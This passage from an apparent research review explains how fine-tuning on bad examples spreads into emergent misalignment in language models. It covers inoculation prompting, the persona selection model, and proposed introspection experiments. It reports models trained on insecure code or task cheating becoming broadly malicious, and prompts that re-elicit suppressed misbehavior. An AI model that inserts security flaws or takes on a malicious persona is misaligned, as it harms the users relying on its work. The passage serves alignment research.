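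The training also affected the models' behavior. Models trained on reactions of an incapable person were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions than models trained on reactions of a capable person. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, they said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

So a few hundred reactions can change both how a model describes itself and how it behaves. To test whether it matters whose reactions they are, Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences in four ways. The table shows how much more often Llama 3.1 8B chose the trained belief in each case.

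| How the training presented the reactions | Increase |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 points |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Bem's theory predicts the top result, because people should learn more about themselves from their own behavior than from someone else's. But it doesn't predict that the model's own thought record would have less effect than the thoughts of a person called Sam. Wu and colleagues conclude that it matters whether the model produces the sentences as its replies, not whether they say "I".

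Whichever presentation the researchers used, the models' judgments about themselves, about Sam and about Jordan, who never appeared in training, changed by similar amounts. An observer who hears someone repeatedly predict their own failure learns something about that person but nothing about Jordan, so the models seem to have picked up a general outlook and applied it to everyone, including themselves. Adding a single direction to an untrained model's activations also moved its choices toward a belief, at best 30% to 60% as far as training did, which fits the shared-character reading.

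The effect also differs from emergent misalignment. The trained models gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1% of the standard questions, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on data known to cause misalignment.

### An outside reason for bad behavior

According to Bem, people discount behavior that has an obvious outside cause. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that looks like an application of this idea. They add an instruction requesting or describing the unwanted behavior to each training example, train as usual, and omit the instruction during testing.

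In the simplest case Tan and colleagues tested, a model trained on replies written in Spanish and in capital letters learns both habits. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish," the model still learns to use capitals but answers in English when the instruction is removed. Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training data containing insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or unpopular tastes. The instruction greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases. When tested without it, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code but did not become broadly harmful.

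The content of the instruction matters. A prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked, but a very similar prompt that mentioned code but not errors did not.

This resembles the case of a student who writes an essay under orders and doesn't conclude that she believes what she wrote. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the bad intent behind the examples. But the instruction isn't much like an order or a payment. If you tell someone she is evil and she then does something bad, you have given her no excuse, and she may well decide you were right. The comparison with discounting works only if the model takes the instruction as a part to play.

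Tan and colleagues also offer an explanation that needs no self-inference. The instruction makes the bad reply less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose the instruction raises the probability of a token in the bad reply from 0.02 to 0.90. By the formula above, the pressure on that token's score falls from 0.98 to 0.10. The model can produce the reply by following the instruction, and most of the behavior disappears when the instruction is removed.

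An experiment with made-up associations supports this. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations could then prevent the model from learning the matching habit, but they had no effect before it had learned the associations. The name Alice only makes writing in capitals more likely and doesn't excuse or justify it.

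Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) gives a rough mathematical account with the same implication, based on how strongly a language model shows a trait in a given context. On this account, the best instruction is the one that makes the untrained model show the most of the bad trait and the least of the trait developers want it to learn. The account doesn't include whether the instruction gives a good reason for the behavior.

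Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, work this out more formally for training that rewards preferred replies. In simplified form, the ideal result of such training is

log P(reply after training) = log P(reply before) + pushes from each rewarded trait + a constant

If preferred replies are overconfident, training also pushes the model toward overconfidence. A prompt that asks for overconfidence raises the "before" term by about the same amount, so training no longer needs to supply that push. Bhalla and colleagues show that developers can get the same result without a prompt, by adding the trait's direction to the model's activations during training or subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, all of these methods reduced unwanted traits, but by different amounts.

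This is good evidence against discounting as the general explanation. The method still works when a model's activations or rewards are adjusted, even though the model is then given no outside reason for its behavior. Discounting might contribute when there is a prompt, but the simpler account already predicts the main effect.

Inoculated models also don't treat the instruction quite as a person would treat an excuse. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code", which hadn't appeared in the models' training, could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports on models whose training prompts used an invented word to mark the setting in which bad behavior occurred. On tests like the training tasks, misalignment was 0.21 under an ordinary prompt, 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, and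 0.43 when it mentioned a simulation. Prompts that negated the original instruction often brought out the bad behavior too, whereas a person who is told that her orders no longer apply should stop following them.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, for two behaviors in Qwen models, a prompt was more likely to bring the behavior back if it put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had been in during training. Similarity of internal state predicted the behavior's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that inoculation ties the bad behavior to a particular internal state, which can still trigger it.

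### The persona selection model

The main rival to self-inference is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. They argue that a language model is like an author who can write many characters, including the assistant. Training on an example, in their view, makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt, so to predict the example's effect we should ask what sort of character that is.

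An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that the model treats the assistant as well-meaning with a probability of 0.9 and as malicious with a probability of 0.1. A well-meaning assistant puts a security flaw in a program without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability that the assistant is malicious becomes

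0.1 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85

If the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would supply it about equally often, so the probability would stay near 0.1. Training doesn't literally do this calculation, but Marks and colleagues think it has a similar effect. They compare inoculation to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

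The reasoning is almost the same as that of Bem's observer, including the discounting, but the author is reasoning about a character, and the assistant isn't examining its own conduct. Weak introspection has no role in this account. An author with perfect insight into her own mind would still decide that a character who sabotages his customers' software is probably a villain.

The persona selection model explains several results in this field without extra assumptions. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no examples of such answers. If descriptions of a character can change a model's behavior, it is less surprising that a misaligned model's self-reports can too. The account also fits the finding that a pattern in GPT-4o's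 activations responds to morally questionable characters and controls emergent misalignment.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, add some support for the idea that fine-tuned models infer a character. They trained two open models on advice written in the voice of an evil character. These models became far more misaligned than models trained on merely incorrect advice, and they kept their general knowledge, whereas incorrect advice reduced it. But the evil character's advice expressed bad intentions much more openly, so all three readings would predict a stronger effect.

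The persona selection model has a harder time explaining cases in which a language model's behavior doesn't match its self-description. Weckauff and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. Tagade and colleagues go further and describe emergent misalignment as the breakdown of a good character, not the adoption of a bad one. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, similarly propose that the language model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

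A supporter could answer that bad examples strengthen several characters at once, such as a villain, a joker and an incompetent, and that the model switches between them. This is plausible, but the account could then explain almost any mixture of answers. Supporters would also have to explain why a liking for out-of-tune recorders should suggest a malicious character. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, including whether a model might have goals that don't belong to any character.

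### Introspective ability and the spread of misalignment

If weak introspection makes models infer their character from their conduct, a model with better introspection should be less affected by bad examples. To test this, researchers would have to vary how well a model can introspect, train it on the same bad examples each time, and measure how far the misalignment spreads. Nobody appears to have done this. Tagade and colleagues came closest, but their work involved models recognizing their own summaries, which requires identifying text and may not involve any internal cue about character.

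*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a vector that made a model better at detecting injected concepts. Researchers could use this vector in a first test of whether fine-tuned models infer a character from their behavior. They could fine-tune two copies of a model on insecure code, one with the vector and one without, and then compare the copies' answers to unrelated questions and their ratings of themselves. If models infer their character from behavior because their internal cues are weak, the copy with the vector should be less misaligned. The persona selection model gives no reason to expect a difference.

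The experiment would need a control vector of the same size that doesn't improve introspection, because Bhalla and colleagues showed that adding a trait's direction to a model's activations during training can itself prevent the model from learning the trait. A more basic problem is that detecting an injected thought about bread is very different from knowing whether one is careless or malicious. The experiment needs models that differ in how well they know their own tendencies, but this knowledge barely improved when Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own answers.
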